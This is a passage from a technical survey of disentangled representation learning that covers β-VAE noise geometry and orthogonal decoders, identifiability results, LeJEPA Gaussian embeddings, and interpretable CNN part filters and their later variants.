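The column for x is (4, −3, 5), with squared length 50. The column for y is (1, 1, −1), with squared length 3. The expected squared error from noise is then 50σx² + 3σy². With σxσy held at 1, this error is smallest when the two terms are equal, at σx² ≈ 0.24 and σy² ≈ 4.1, where it is 2√(50 × 3) ≈ 24.5. Because the decoder is much more sensitive to x, x gets most of the precision.

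If we rotate the code by 45° and adjust the decoder to match, the decoder can draw exactly the same images, but the squared column lengths are now 30.5 and 22.5, and the minimum noise penalty rises to 2√(30.5 × 22.5) ≈ 52.4. Because the two features are now about equally important, giving one more precision than the other helps little.

| Rotation of the code | Squared column lengths | Angle between columns | Least noise cost |
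|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50 and 3 | 109° | 24.5 |
| 45° | 30.5 and 22.5 | 26° | 52.4 |
| About 5°, the best angle | 50.3 and 2.7 | 90° | 23.2 |

The squared lengths add up to 53 in every row. A rotation only changes how this total is divided, and because the cost depends on the product of the lengths, the most unequal division has the lowest cost. Geometry also explains why the lowest-cost columns are at right angles. The two columns span a parallelogram whose area is √134 at every rotation. The product of their lengths is at least this area and equals it only when the parallelogram is a rectangle, so the cost cannot fall below 2√134 ≈ 23.2.

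The same argument works for more features, with volume in place of area. For nonlinear decoders, Rolínek and colleagues prove a local version. They hold fixed the error that remains without noise and minimise the logarithm of the error that noise adds. At every optimum, the columns of the decoder's Jacobian are orthogonal at each image, so each feature changes the pixels in a direction at right angles to the changes from the others.

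Orthogonal features need not be the meaningful ones, as the example shows. If x and y are the real factors, the main feature at the rotation with the lowest loss is 0.996x − 0.084y, which includes a little of y. The error is small because x has a far larger effect than y, but it could be much larger for two concepts with similar effects on the same pixels. For example, a beard and a shadow across the chin both darken the lower face, so their effects are far from orthogonal. A network whose features must have orthogonal effects has to divide up the darkening in some other way.

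### Removing the restriction

One can test this explanation by letting the posterior tilt and checking whether disentanglement disappears. Rolínek and colleagues did this by training a β-VAE on dSprites with an encoder that computed a full covariance matrix. They scored disentanglement from 0 to 1, with a high score when one feature carries much more information about a factor than any other feature does. The normal β-VAE averaged 0.33, the full-covariance version 0.12, and a plain autoencoder 0.09. The full-covariance version's decoder was also much less orthogonal, with a distance from orthogonality of 1.73, compared with 0.76 for the normal β-VAE and 1.86 for a random decoder. Disentanglement scores varied a lot between runs, but among β-VAEs that differed in their random start and length of training, those with more orthogonal decoders tended to score higher.

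Simon and colleagues repeated the test in 2026 with a different replacement. They attached a normalizing flow, an invertible network that can turn a simple distribution into a complicated one, to the posterior of a β-VAE and left the rest of the model and its training unchanged. The flow lets the model match N(0, I) more closely, but the features became less disentangled. On a score of the same kind, the average over ten runs fell from 0.107 to 0.044 on dSprites and from 0.228 to 0.062 on 3D Shapes, a set of images of a simple object in a room. If statistical independence separated the factors, the scores should have risen. Simon and colleagues add that normalizing flows trained by themselves on images face the same pressure towards independent features as VAEs but, in their standard form, don't produce disentangled ones.

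In a third comparison, Allen (2026) varied β in VAEs trained on dSprites with diagonal and with full covariance matrices (*Disentanglement as Identifiable Pushforward Factorisation*, a revision of work from 2024). Disentanglement broadly rose with β in the diagonal models but showed no clear trend in the full-covariance models.

Allen also gives an exact equation for what Rolínek and colleagues derived approximately. For a decoder d(z) that assumes Gaussian pixel noise of variance v, the best Gaussian posterior for an image x has a covariance matrix Σ that satisfies

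Σ⁻¹ = I + (1/βv) E[JᵀJ − (x − d(z))ᵀH]

where the average E runs over the posterior and H contains the decoder's second derivatives. The entries of JᵀJ outside the diagonal are the inner products between different columns of the Jacobian, so they are zero when the columns are orthogonal. A diagonal posterior can be the best one only if the right side is diagonal as well, which gives training a reason to move the decoder in that direction.

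The equation also helps explain why VAEs disentangle unreliably. It constrains only an average over the posterior, and only the combination of the two terms, so off-diagonal entries in one can cancel those in the other. A larger β widens the posteriors, which applies the constraint across more of the code space and makes the regions for different images overlap. This fits the proof by Mathieu and colleagues that β mainly rewards wide posteriors. That reward doesn't depend on the choice of axes, but it strengthens the preference for particular axes that comes from the diagonal covariance.

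### Factors with equal effects

The noise penalty cannot separate two factors whose effects are equally large. Suppose two columns are orthogonal and each has a squared length of 10. Any rotation leaves them orthogonal with the same squared lengths, so the lowest penalty is 2√(10 × 10) = 20 at every angle. The blurred dot that Burgess and colleagues used is such a case, at least away from the edges of the picture. Moving a round dot right, up or along either diagonal changes the image by the same amount, so a code with two diagonal coordinates would have no higher a penalty than one with a horizontal and a vertical coordinate.

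Exact ties may be rare, but near ties cause almost the same problem. With orthogonal columns of squared length 12 and 10, the lowest cost is 21.9, and the worst rotation raises it only to 22. Other influences on training could easily outweigh such a small difference.

The size of a factor's effect also depends on the data set. The KL term pushes each informative feature to a variance of about 1, so the effect is measured by how much the pixels change per standard deviation of the factor. Collecting photographs with a wider range of lighting would increase the effect of lighting, which might create or remove a tie with another factor.

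### How much depends on the benchmark data

Zietlow, Rolínek and Martius (2021), in *Demystifying Inductive Biases for β-VAE Based Architectures*, attribute most of the VAE's success to a property of the test images. Earlier work had shown that the decoder's columns become orthogonal, but not which orthogonal directions they take. For a linear VAE, they prove that the features match those of principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the direction in which the data vary most, then the direction of greatest variation at right angles to it, and so on. In a nonlinear VAE the noise reaches only nearby codes, so the features depend on how the images vary in a small neighbourhood. They hypothesise that in dSprites and 3D Shapes these local directions of greatest variation happen to coincide with the factors that the designers chose.

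If so, a faint change to the images could destroy disentanglement without altering the factors. Zietlow and colleagues made such a change in three steps.

1. They trained β-VAEs from several random starts and picked the most disentangled and the most entangled one.
2. They froze both encoders and trained another network to compute, from the true factors of each image, a faint pattern to add to it. This network learned patterns that made the images easier to reconstruct from the entangled code and harder to reconstruct from the disentangled one.
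3. They added the patterns to the whole data set and trained new models on it from scratch.

The patterns changed no pixel by more than 0.1 on dSprites or 0.175 on 3D Shapes. As a control, Zietlow and colleagues added random noise within the same limits. They also tested SlowVAE and permutation contrastive learning (PCL), two methods designed for sequences in which the factors change over time. Only SlowVAE is a VAE. The table gives average scores over ten runs, on a scale from 0 to 1.

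| Method | dSprites, original | dSprites, patterns | dSprites, noise | 3D Shapes, original | 3D Shapes, patterns | 3D Shapes, noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| β-VAE | 0.23 | 0.07 | 0.14 | 0.60 | 0.09 | 0.66 |
| FactorVAE | 0.27 | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.27 | 0.07 | 0.33 |
| β-TCVAE | 0.25 | 0.14 | 0.20 | 0.58 | 0.24 | 0.60 |
| SlowVAE | 0.39 | 0.27 | 0.37 | 0.53 | 0.13 | 0.60 |
| PCL | 0.21 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.44 | 0.47 | 0.40 |

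The results on 3D Shapes are hard to explain in any other way. Every VAE lost more than half its score when the patterns were added, but none when random noise was added. PCL, which does not rely on local variance, did as well as before, so the factors could evidently still be found. Changing the regularization strength did not help much, except at settings so strong that the models switched off necessary features. The dSprites results are weaker evidence, since the β-VAE lost much of its score with noise alone, and noise hurt FactorVAE more than the patterns did. Images in dSprites differ little from one another, and Zietlow and colleagues think the noise obscured minor factors such as orientation.

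But a network had to search for these patterns, so the experiment shows that the alignment is fragile, not that natural images lack it. Zietlow and colleagues leave open whether real data have the same convenient structure. Their finding is compatible with the explanation from diagonal covariance, because under the impossibility theorem, alignment requires a bias in the method and a matching one in the data. The remaining disagreement is over whether the match is a coincidence in a few benchmarks or follows from what it means to be a separate factor.

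### Deriving the factors from orthogonal effects

Allen and Simon et al. both argue that when features line up with meaningful factors, this follows from what a factor is. Each defines factors by how they act on the output and proves that the data determine the factors under this definition.

In Allen's account, a generator is disentangled if the density of its outputs splits into independent one-dimensional densities, one for each feature. Two conditions on the generator are together necessary and sufficient for this. The features must change the output in orthogonal directions, and the strength sᵢ of each feature's effect must depend on that feature alone. The reason is visible in the formula for the density of an output g(z) when the effects are orthogonal:

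p(g(z)) = ∏ᵢ pᵢ(zᵢ)/sᵢ(z)

Where a feature has a strong effect, it spreads its outputs over a greater distance, which lowers their density. If sᵢ also depended on another feature, the i-th term would change with that feature and the terms would no longer be independent.

Allen then proves identifiability. If the true generator and the trained decoder both meet these conditions, both start from N(0, I), and produce the same distribution of outputs, then the decoder recovers the true independent components up to order and sign. The factors may all be Gaussian, but in the linear case their effect sizes must all differ, and the nonlinear theorem has a similar condition on the curvature of the log density.

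This result depends heavily on which factors one counts as the true ones. If someone generated data from the three-pixel example with Gaussian x and y, a linear VAE would find the feature 0.996x − 0.084y. Allen would say it has recovered the true components, because nothing in the data distinguishes x and y from other rotations, but a person who wanted to know about x would see a small error.

The condition on effect strength is also easy to break. *Beyond Uniform Local Isometry and Topology* (Gupta, Gao and Tolooshams, 2026) gives the example of an object of varying hue and size on a black background. Changing the hue alters every pixel of the object, so its effect grows in proportion to the object's width. Changing the size alters only the pixels along the edge, so its effect grows with the square root of the width. The effect of hue therefore depends on size, which violates Allen's condition,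 even though the two factors are statistically independent and a person could easily tell them apart.

Simon and colleagues allow effect strengths to depend on other factors. They assume the following instead.

- The generator is smooth and invertible, even at the extremes of each factor's range. Pushing one factor to its limit neither cancels the effect of another nor sends the output to infinity.
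- At every point, the factors change the output in orthogonal directions.
- There are no purely joint effects. Any interaction between factors already shows when they vary one at a time.
- Either the factors are independent and at most one of them is Gaussian, or they may be dependent but have bounded ranges and can occur in every combination.

Any two models that satisfy these assumptions and produce the same data have the same factors, except that the factors may be in a different order and each may be stretched differently.

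Allen notes, citing earlier proofs, that orthogonal effects would not be enough by themselves. For the ball on a field, distance and angle from a fixed point act in orthogonal directions, just as the coordinates along the sides do. But on a rectangular field the ball can be farther away toward a corner than toward a side, so not every distance can occur with every angle. The coordinates along the sides can occur in any combination, so the assumption about combinations selects them. This assumption is much weaker than independence. Altitude and temperature, for example, are correlated, but a heated room on a mountain is possible.

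The proof starts from factors that combine freely, which fill a box after suitable stretching. A map from one model's box to another's has to take corners to corners and edges to edges. Only one factor changes along an edge, so the map can only reorder or flip the axes there. The same holds in the interior because the factors have no joint effects. If the factors are independent and have unlimited range, one ambiguity can remain, a fixed rotation that changes neither the distribution of the factors nor the strength of their effects. Two Gaussian factors with equal effects allow such a rotation at any angle. Simon and colleagues exclude it by permitting only one Gaussian factor, and Allen excludes it by ruling out equal effects.

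#### The experiments

To test the theory, Simon and colleagues trained 720 normalizing flows on artificial data with three, six or nine factors. The factors were independent in half of the data sets and dependent in the other half. Half of the flows were trained with an extra penalty that is zero only when the effects are orthogonal. The penalty is the logarithm of the product of the column lengths minus the logarithm of the volume that the columns span. The same comparison decided the three-pixel example, where the penalty would be 0.06 for the original decoder and 0.82 after the 45° rotation.

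All the flows fitted the data about equally well, but they differed greatly in how well they recovered the factors. With six independent factors, the average correlation between each true factor and its matching feature was 0.71 without the penalty and 0.96 with it. An ordinary VAE (0.82) and a β-TCVAE (0.89) fell in between, as expected of models that encourage orthogonal effects only indirectly. A stricter score, which compares the best feature for a factor with the second best, rose from 0.08 to 0.61 with the penalty. Results were similar for dependent factors, which supports the claim that disentanglement doesn't require independence.

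Simon and colleagues built the data to satisfy the assumptions, so these experiments confirm that a network can find the factors when the assumptions hold. They provide little evidence about photographs, because each observation was a short list of numbers. The method also computes the whole Jacobian at every training step, which takes too much computation for images. Even on this data, some runs with nine factors got stuck in solutions where the code space had folded over on itself. An extra loss that kept points near the boundary in place made this less likely, but it requires some knowledge of the factors' range.

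#### Why this does not contradict the theorem

The result of Simon and colleagues is logically consistent with the theorem of Locatello and colleagues, although Simon and colleagues present it as a challenge to the view that unsupervised disentanglement is impossible. The theorem constructs an entangled model with the same outputs as a disentangled one, without restricting the entangled model's generator. In the three-pixel example, rotating the code by 45° gives a generator whose two features push the output in directions only 26° apart. Under the theorem, this generator explains the data equally well. Simon and colleagues exclude it because its effects are not orthogonal. Their assumptions are therefore an explicit inductive bias of the kind the theorem requires, and they prove that this bias is enough for disentanglement.

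It remains unclear whether the factors people care about satisfy the assumptions. Simon and colleagues include orthogonal effects in their definition of a concept, so they do not treat orthogonality as something to check in each data set. But the beard and the shadow, which are different concepts by any ordinary standard, fail this definition. Circular factors, such as hue or the rotation of a sprite, do not fit either, because they have no extremes and cannot form the side of a box. In experiments by Gupta and colleagues, the β-VAE feature most closely related to hue covered only part of the colour circle, and which part depended on the starting image.

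### Gaussian embeddings without a decoder

Since late 2025, a different family of models has revived the standard Gaussian as a training target. *LeJEPA* (2025), by Randall Balestriero and Yann LeCun, trains an encoder with no decoder. The encoder receives two views of the same thing, such as two crops of a photograph, and learns to give them similar codes, called embeddings. It could do this by giving every image the same embedding, which would be useless, so LeJEPA adds a penalty called SIGReg that pushes the pooled embeddings towards N(0, I). Balestriero and LeCun chose this target because they proved that it minimises the expected error over a broad range of later prediction tasks. Their proof does not address whether people can interpret the features.

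As described in *SPHERE-JEPA* (2026), the penalty projects a batch of embeddings onto many random directions and compares the values along each direction with N(0, 1). By the Cramér–Wold theorem, if the projections match in every direction, the embeddings as a whole follow N(0, I). All directions are equally likely to be chosen, so the feature axes have no special role.

The other part of the loss doesn't depend on the choice of axes either, because it is based on the distance between the embeddings of two views, and rotating all embeddings together doesn't change that distance. A VAE's diagonal noise breaks this symmetry, but LeJEPA adds no noise to its embeddings. An ideal LeJEPA encoder and a rotated copy of it therefore have the same loss.

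Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero (2026), in *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?*, prove that this rotation can be the only thing left undetermined. They assume that the world has independent Gaussian factors z, and that the second view comes from slightly altered factors

z′ = ρz + √(1 − ρ²) η

where η is fresh Gaussian noise and ρ, between 0 and 1, sets how similar the views are. If the embeddings follow N(0, I), have as many features as there are factors, and are as similar across views as possible, they equal Qz for some rotation or reflection Q. This holds however complicated the process that turns factors into images.

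The proof breaks each feature, as a function of the factors, into a linear part, a quadratic part, a cubic part and so on. Across the two views, the linear part has correlation ρ, the quadratic part ρ² and the cubic part ρ³. At ρ = 0.9 these are 0.9, 0.81 and 0.73. Any nonlinear part makes the feature less similar across the two views, so the best features are purely linear. Klindt and colleagues also prove that, among worlds with independent factors and additive noise, only Gaussian factors guarantee this linear recovery.

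The Gaussian thus helps to undo an unknown nonlinear process. For many purposes, the leftover rotation does no harm. A linear probe, which is a weighted sum of features fitted with labelled examples, can still recover any factor. Planning also works equally well, as long as plans are scored by distances and not by particular axes. But someone who inspects a single feature of Qz may see a mixture of every factor.

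The guarantee also depends on the kind of factors. *Beyond Gaussian Worlds* (2026) extends the theory to factors such as the direction from which a camera views an object, which lies on a sphere, and the two joint angles of a robot arm, which lie on a torus. The Gaussian is no longer unique for such factors, and the paper recommends a target that matches the shape of the factor space.

Real LeJEPA embeddings do not quite match the Gaussian target, N(0, I). Das and Chaudhari (2026), in *LeJEPA Features Are Not Isotropic, and Should Not Be*, find that SIGReg is too weak to enforce this target and that the two parts of the loss conflict. In N(0, I), the length of an embedding is independent of its direction, but the part of the loss that brings views together links the two. When Das and Chaudhari stopped requiring independence and controlled length and direction separately, training on ImageNet-1k,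 a standard set of photographs, matched LeJEPA's accuracy in 4.7 times fewer passes through the data and ended 1.8 percentage points higher. Real embeddings may therefore have some preferred directions, but the higher accuracy is not evidence that these directions correspond to factors.

*Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (2026) shows that if two encoders have learned the same k-dimensional embedding up to a rotation, k matching pairs of inputs in general position, such as images with their captions, are enough to determine that rotation. This aligns the encoders with each other, but their shared axes may still mean nothing to a person.

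*DSReg* (2026) concludes that no criterion based only on the distribution of Gaussian features can recover individual factors. Rotating the features would detectably change a distribution such as the sharply peaked Laplace, but not a Gaussian. Recovering the factors therefore requires another observable signal that changes when the features rotate. In a VAE, the reconstruction error caused by diagonal noise provides one. LeJEPA's loss has no such signal, so finding a concept in its embeddings requires a probe trained on labelled examples.

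## Training each filter to detect one object part

The interpretable convolutional neural network (CNN), which Zhang and colleagues presented in 2018, uses positions in the image, rather than a noisy code, to keep its features apart. Its loss penalises a filter for having more than one peak of activity in an image. It therefore favours a filter that responds only to a cat's head over one that also responds to the legs and so has several peaks.

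### Filters and feature maps

A convolutional network processes a picture in layers, each with up to several hundred filters. A filter is a small block of weights, here covering 3 × 3 positions and deep enough to span every map from the layer below. The network slides this block across those maps, and at each position it multiplies the values under the block by the weights and adds up the products. A step called ReLU then replaces negative sums with zero. The result is the filter's feature map, an n × n grid of numbers showing where and how strongly the filter responded. In the networks discussed here, n is usually between 6 and 14.

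Filters in the lower layers mostly respond to edges, colours and textures, while those in the upper layers respond to larger shapes. Zhang and colleagues therefore modified only the top of the network. They took classifiers that others had trained on 1.2 million photographs, turned every filter in the highest convolutional layer into a part filter, and added a second layer of part filters above it. In VGG-16, a widely used classifier, the new layer has 512 filters. They then trained the whole network on pictures of animals.

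### One template for every position

Nobody decides in advance which part a filter should detect, and the part can appear anywhere in a picture. Zhang and colleagues therefore define n² templates, one for each position μ on the map. Each template is an n × n grid that describes an ideal response to a part at μ. Its entries are

tᵢⱼ = τ · max(1 − b·d/n, −1)

where d is the number of horizontal and vertical steps from cell (i, j) to μ, τ is 0.5/n², and the slope b is 4. One more template, the negative template, has −τ in every cell and represents pictures without the part. The score of a map x on a template T is the sum of the products of matching cells, Σ xᵢⱼtᵢⱼ.

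On a 3 × 3 map, τ = 0.5/9 ≈ 0.056. Each positional template has the value 0.056 at its own position, −0.019 one step away and −0.056 everywhere else. A map with a single peak of 10 and zeros elsewhere scores 0.56 on the template for the peak's position, −0.19 on the templates for positions one step away, and −0.56 on all the others, including the negative template.

Now suppose the map has peaks of 10 in two opposite corners. Its best templates are those for the two corners, but with either one, the far peak's −0.56 cancels the near peak's 0.56, so the score is 0. If the templates were zero away from their own positions, both maps would score 0.56.

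### From scores to a loss

The loss for a filter depends on how clearly its maps match particular templates. Zhang and colleagues convert each score into a probability,

p(x|T) = exp(score of x on T) / Z_T

where Z_T is the sum of exp(score) over the maps of all training images. All n² + 1 templates have the same prior probability. The loss is minus the mutual information between the set of maps X and the set of templates **T**:

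Loss = −MI(X; **T**) = −Σ_T p(T) Σₓ p(x|T) log [p(x|T) / p(x)]

Mutual information is high when a map leaves little doubt about which template it matches, and when different maps match different templates. The loss splits into three terms:

Loss = −H(**T**) + H(**T**′|X) + Σₓ p(**T**⁺, x) H(**T**⁺|x)

H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty, and **T**⁺ is the set of positional templates. The first term is constant. The second is the uncertainty about whether a map matches any positional template or the negative one (**T**′ stands for these two options). This uncertainty is low when the filter responds clearly to one category and does not respond to the others. The third is the uncertainty about which positional template a map matches, and it is low when the map has a single peak.

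The 3 × 3 case shows the difference between the last two terms. This example uses peaks of 100 and assumes for simplicity that Z_T is the same for every template. A map with one peak in the centre matches the central template with a probability above 99%, so both entropies are close to zero. A map with peaks in two opposite corners almost certainly doesn't match the negative template, so its category entropy is also close to zero. But the two corner templates are equally likely, so its spatial entropy is ln 2, or about 0.69 nats.

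With a single peak of 10, the central template would have a probability of only 22%. The loss therefore rewards strong responses as well as concentrated ones. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2019) report such an effect in the longer journal version, *Interpretable CNNs for Object Classification*. In one VGG-16 trained on six animals, the average peak on a filter's own category was 949 with the filter loss and 41 without it. On other categories, it was 82 with the loss and 13 without it.

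An empty map scores 0 on every template, but dividing by Z_T gives it a higher probability under the negative template than under the positional ones. This is because maps with high peaks greatly increase Z_T for the positional templates but add almost nothing to it for the negative template.

### Giving each filter a category

Computing the exact gradient of this loss would require every template for every map. Zhang and colleagues use only one template per map, arguing that the others contribute little once training is under way. To choose it, the program first assigns each filter the category whose images produce the largest total response on average. For an image of that category, the program uses the template at the map's highest peak, and training strengthens the response around the peak and weakens it farther away. For any other image, the program uses the negative template, and training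 weakens the response everywhere.

This reinforces small early differences in a filter's responses. A filter that at first responds slightly more to cats than to dogs becomes a cat filter, and training then suppresses its response to dogs. The program adds the filter loss to the ordinary classification loss, with a weight that depends on the size of the responses and declines during training.

### The mask

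The network also uses the templates outside the loss. Whenever it processes a picture, during training or afterwards, it finds the cell with the highest value in each part filter's map and multiplies the map, cell by cell, by the template for that position. It then sets negative products to zero and passes the result to the next layer.

On a 3 × 3 map, the mask keeps only the peak. On a 14 × 14 map, the template is positive up to three steps from the peak, so the mask keeps a diamond of 25 of the 196 cells. It removes everything outside the diamond, regardless of how well the filter has learned its part.

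The mask never uses the negative template, because a new picture has no category label. A filter for cat heads therefore passes on its strongest response even if the picture shows no cat. When the network wrongly classified a picture as containing an animal, Zhang and colleagues could locate the regions that its filters had misidentified as particular parts.

### Tests on animal parts

Zhang and colleagues needed pictures in which people had already marked the parts, so they used six animal categories from Pascal VOC Part, thirty from a set based on ImageNet, and a collection of about 11,800 bird photographs.

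Their first measure, part interpretability, adapts a method from *Network Dissection*. For each filter, it works as follows.

1. Collect the filter's maps for all test images and keep the highest 0.5% of cells. On 14 × 14 maps, this is about one cell per image on average.
2. Enlarge these cells to the regions of the picture that they respond to.
3. Compare each region with the outline of each part, such as the head or torso. The overlap is the area they share divided by the area they cover together, and an overlap above 0.2 counts as a match.
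4. For each part, calculate the share of images with a match. The filter's score is the share for its best part.

The average score rose from 0.495 to 0.770 for VGG-16 networks trained to recognise one animal each. The table also gives percentage accuracy on Pascal VOC classification for networks that recognise a single category and for networks that choose among all six with the standard softmax loss. Each cell shows the ordinary network's result first and the interpretable one's second.

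| Network | Part interpretability, one category | Accuracy, one category | Accuracy, six categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 0.348 → 0.654 | 95.40 → 93.93 | not tested |
| VGG-M | 0.357 → 0.708 | 96.82 → 94.17 | 81.93 → 88.03 |
| VGG-S | 0.257 → 0.390 | 97.74 → 95.47 | 78.15 → 86.13 |
| VGG-16 | 0.495 → 0.770 | 98.66 → 95.39 | 89.71 → 91.60 |

An overlap of 0.2 is lenient, because a region can meet it while missing most of the part. It is stricter, though, than the 0.04 used in *Network Dissection*.

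The second measure, location instability, tracks how much a filter's position on the object varies between images, and it does not require outlines. If a filter always marks the shoulder, the distance from its peak to the centre of the head should vary little. Zhang and colleagues divide this distance by the image's diagonal and take its standard deviation over the 100 images with the strongest responses. They then average over filters and landmarks. For VGG-16, instability fell from 0.139 to 0.096 on Pascal VOC, from 0.144 to 0.085 on the thirty animals and from 0.137 to 0.076 on the birds.

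The accuracy results are mixed. VGG-16's error rate rose from 1.34% to 4.61% with one category, but every network improved with six. Zhang and colleagues suggest that filters with a clear meaning early in training make the rest of the training easier. But the interpretable networks also had one more convolutional layer than the ordinary ones, which may account for part of the gain. The largest test had thirty categories, and Zhang and colleagues expect accuracy to fall with many more, because each category would get only a few filters.

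### How much the filter loss contributes

Both the filter loss and the mask favour a single compact response, which also scores well on the tests. The part interpretability scores are especially hard to judge because Zhang and colleagues computed them on masked maps. The ordinary networks had no mask, so any stray responses lowered their scores. Some of the rise from 0.495 to 0.770 could therefore come from masking the maps rather than from what the filters learned.

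The journal version measures the effect of each of these influences on location instability separately. The table shows the results for the top two filter layers of VGG-16 on Pascal VOC. Lower values are better.

| Version of VGG-16 | Top layer | Layer below |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.139 | – |
| With an extra ordinary layer | 0.125 | 0.139 |
| With an extra layer and masks, no filter loss | 0.094 | 0.134 |
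| With an extra layer, masks and filter loss | 0.096 | 0.126 |

In the top layer, the masks account for the whole improvement over the network with an extra ordinary layer, and the filter loss adds nothing. The same is true of the other three networks, where the versions with and without the loss differ by at most 0.002. A filter's own mask can't move the filter's peak, because the template is highest there. So the masks must help indirectly, probably because the layer below has already reduced each map the top layer receives to one spot.

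In the lower layer, which receives unmasked maps, the filter loss reduces instability more than the masks do. On the thirty animals, instability in this layer was 0.142 in the ordinary network, 0.136 with masks alone, and 0.118 with both the masks and the loss.

Zhang and colleagues also measured what they call semantic purity, the share of a filter's total response that falls inside the diamond before the mask removes the rest. In VGG-16 on Pascal VOC, the filter loss raised it from 37% to 57%. The loss directly trains something close to this measure, so a rise was expected. Even with the loss, 43% of the response fell outside the diamond. Published visualisations show the maps after masking, so they make the filters look cleaner than they are.

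Individual filters became more useful for classification. Zhang and colleagues tried to distinguish birds from random images using only the highest value in one filter's map. Average accuracy across all filters in the top layer of VGG-16 was 72.1% in the ordinary network and 82.4% in the interpretable one.

### What a part filter cannot represent

Training makes a filter respond to some part but doesn't name that part. The part may not have a name, as with half of a head or the region where the torso meets the tail. For the journal version, Zhang and colleagues named filters by hand. In the bird network, 37% of the labels were "torso", 21% "neck" and 19% "head". In the cat network, 56% were "eye" and 33% "nose & mouth". Several filters can therefore share a name, and someone inspecting the network would still have to find out how they differ.

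The templates also restrict the shape of a part. They fit a compact patch, but not a long tail or the sky behind a bird. The method excludes textures because Zhang and colleagues assume that a pattern repeated across an object is a texture and not a part. By the same reasoning, a cat's left and right eyes need separate filters.

The method also assumes that each picture contains only one object, because a second cat would produce a second head and so a second peak. It further assumes that different categories have no parts in common. If cats' eyes and dogs' eyes look alike, a filter assigned to cats still has to respond to cats' eyes but not dogs'. Zhang and colleagues planned to add filters for textures and for parts shared by several categories.

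The experiments left out residual networks, a common type of classifier in which skip connections add a layer's input to its output. This addition can mix patterns from several filters in one feature map, so a loss on that map would not isolate any one filter.

Part filters may also make a network slightly easier to fool. Zhang and colleagues measured the average size of the pixel changes needed to mislead the bird classifiers. With part filters, it fell from 0.00302 to 0.00243 for VGG-M and from 0.00293 to 0.00280 for VGG-16, but the variation between images was larger than either difference.

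### A separate network to explain the first

One way to avoid the loss of accuracy is to leave the classifier unchanged. In *Unsupervised Learning of Neural Networks to Explain Neural Networks*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2018) attach a second network, the explainer, to a trained classifier. The explainer takes the feature maps from one of the classifier's upper layers and learns to reconstruct the features that the classifier computes from them in later layers. This training needs no category labels.

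The explainer processes information along two routes. One has two layers of part filters, with the same filter loss and masks as before. The other has an ordinary layer, because parts alone don't carry enough information about textures to reconstruct the features. A learned weight p sets the share of the part route, and the training loss includes −log p to increase it. In the VGG networks, p ended between about 0.8 and 0.96. For AlexNet on the birds, it was 0.58.

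Part locations were steadier in the explainer than in the classifier. The explainer's location instability was 36% to 69% of the classifier's for networks trained on a single category, and 72% to 85% for networks trained on six. Zhang and colleagues fed the reconstructed features back into the classifier to see how much information the explainer had lost. The error rate on six categories rose from 2.03% to 2.17% for VGG-16 and from 5.95% to 6.97% for VGG-S.

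The explainer leaves the original network's decisions unchanged, but its part filters belong to a second network that imitates the first. The small rise in error suggests that the imitation is good overall, but the two networks may still rely on different parts in a particular picture. Some of the information also passes through the ordinary route, which remains as hard to read as before.

### Groups of filters in place of templates

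Shen, Wei and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretable Compositional Convolutional Neural Networks*, object that the earlier filters can represent only parts in "ball-like areas". They drop the templates and divide the filters of a layer into groups, usually five. Filters in the same group should respond at the same places, and those in different groups at different places. The similarity of filters i and j is

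sᵢⱼ = ρᵢⱼ + 1

where ρᵢⱼ is the correlation between their maps across all training images. The loss rewards each group for having a large share of its total similarity within the group. The program alternates between training the network and regrouping the filters.

This loss doesn't specify a shape, so a group of filters can cover a whole torso or the background. Shen and colleagues compared networks whose filters covered equal shares of the image, measuring how consistently each filter responded to the same labelled region. Their filters were more consistent than those of the interpretable CNN. Filters in ordinary networks were hardly more consistent than maps randomly shuffled between images.

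Shen and colleagues also ran the 2018 method on a residual network (ResNet-18) and a densely connected network (DenseNet-121), two types that the original tests had left out. The table shows percentage accuracy for recognising single animal categories in Pascal VOC.

| Network | Ordinary | Interpretable CNN | Compositional CNN |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 98.66 | 95.39 | 97.12 |
| ResNet-18 | 97.77 | 93.30 | 96.90 |
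| DenseNet-121 | 98.29 | 96.55 | 97.52 |

The 2018 method therefore works on residual networks, but it lowered ResNet-18's accuracy by about 4.5 points. The compositional network lost less accuracy in all three cases. With six categories, however, VGG-16 was more accurate as an interpretable CNN (91.60%) than as a compositional one (87.51%). This is not an independent replication, since Quanshi Zhang is an author of both papers.

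### A part-shaped map with whole-object content

All these methods assume that a response located at the beak carries information about the beak. Aniraj, Dantas and colleagues (2026) tested this assumption in *Metonymy in vision models undermines attention-based interpretability*. They studied vision transformers, a newer type of image model in which every patch of a picture can exchange information with every other, and compared two ways of getting features for a part. Late masking runs the model on the whole picture, then averages the features at the part's location. Early masking blocks the exchange of information between parts from the first layer on, so the features can depend only on that part of the picture.

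Their measure, part specificity, is how much better a simple classifier predicts a part's attributes, such as the shape of a beak, from that part's features than from those of other parts. A low value does not necessarily mean leakage, because a bird's head and wings are often the same colour. Early masking shows how specific the features could be without leakage.

On photographs of faces, DINOv2's specificity was 0.018 with late masking, meaning that features from the wrong part of the face predicted an attribute almost as well as features from the right part. With early masking, it was 0.265. Across the seven models that Aniraj and colleagues tested both ways, early masking raised specificity by a factor of 4 to 15 on faces and 1.2 to 3.7 on birds.

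They did not test the 2018 network, but it applies its mask in a late layer. With the extra layer, each cell in VGG-16's top feature map has a receptive field 228 pixels wide, and the input images are usually 224 pixels wide. A much smaller region normally has most of the influence, so leakage may be weaker than in a transformer. But neither part interpretability nor location instability would detect it, because both measure where a filter responds, not what the response depends on.

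Aniraj and colleagues propose a two-stage model. The first stage finds the parts, and the second processes each one separately. On chest X-rays, the part that best predicted a disease overlapped the region radiologists had marked 76% of the time, compared with 58% for a one-stage model. The two-stage model requires roughly twice as much computation.

### Parts shared between categories

Later work has also dropped the requirement that each part belong to one category. *Beyond Patches* (2025) describes a network that scores how strongly each location belongs to each part. Training pulls a part's features towards a learned reference vector, called a prototype, but leaves a margin so the same part can look different in different classes.

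*DisParQ* (Pardyl, Gairola and colleagues, 2026) goes further by learning parts without category labels. It uses a trained DINOv2 model, which it leaves unchanged, and learns a dictionary of 1,024 prototypes. For each picture, it selects the 16 prototypes that best match the image features and assigns every location to exactly one of them. It also records an attribute for each selected part, which is a coarse code for how the example differs from the prototype, such as in the type of wheel.

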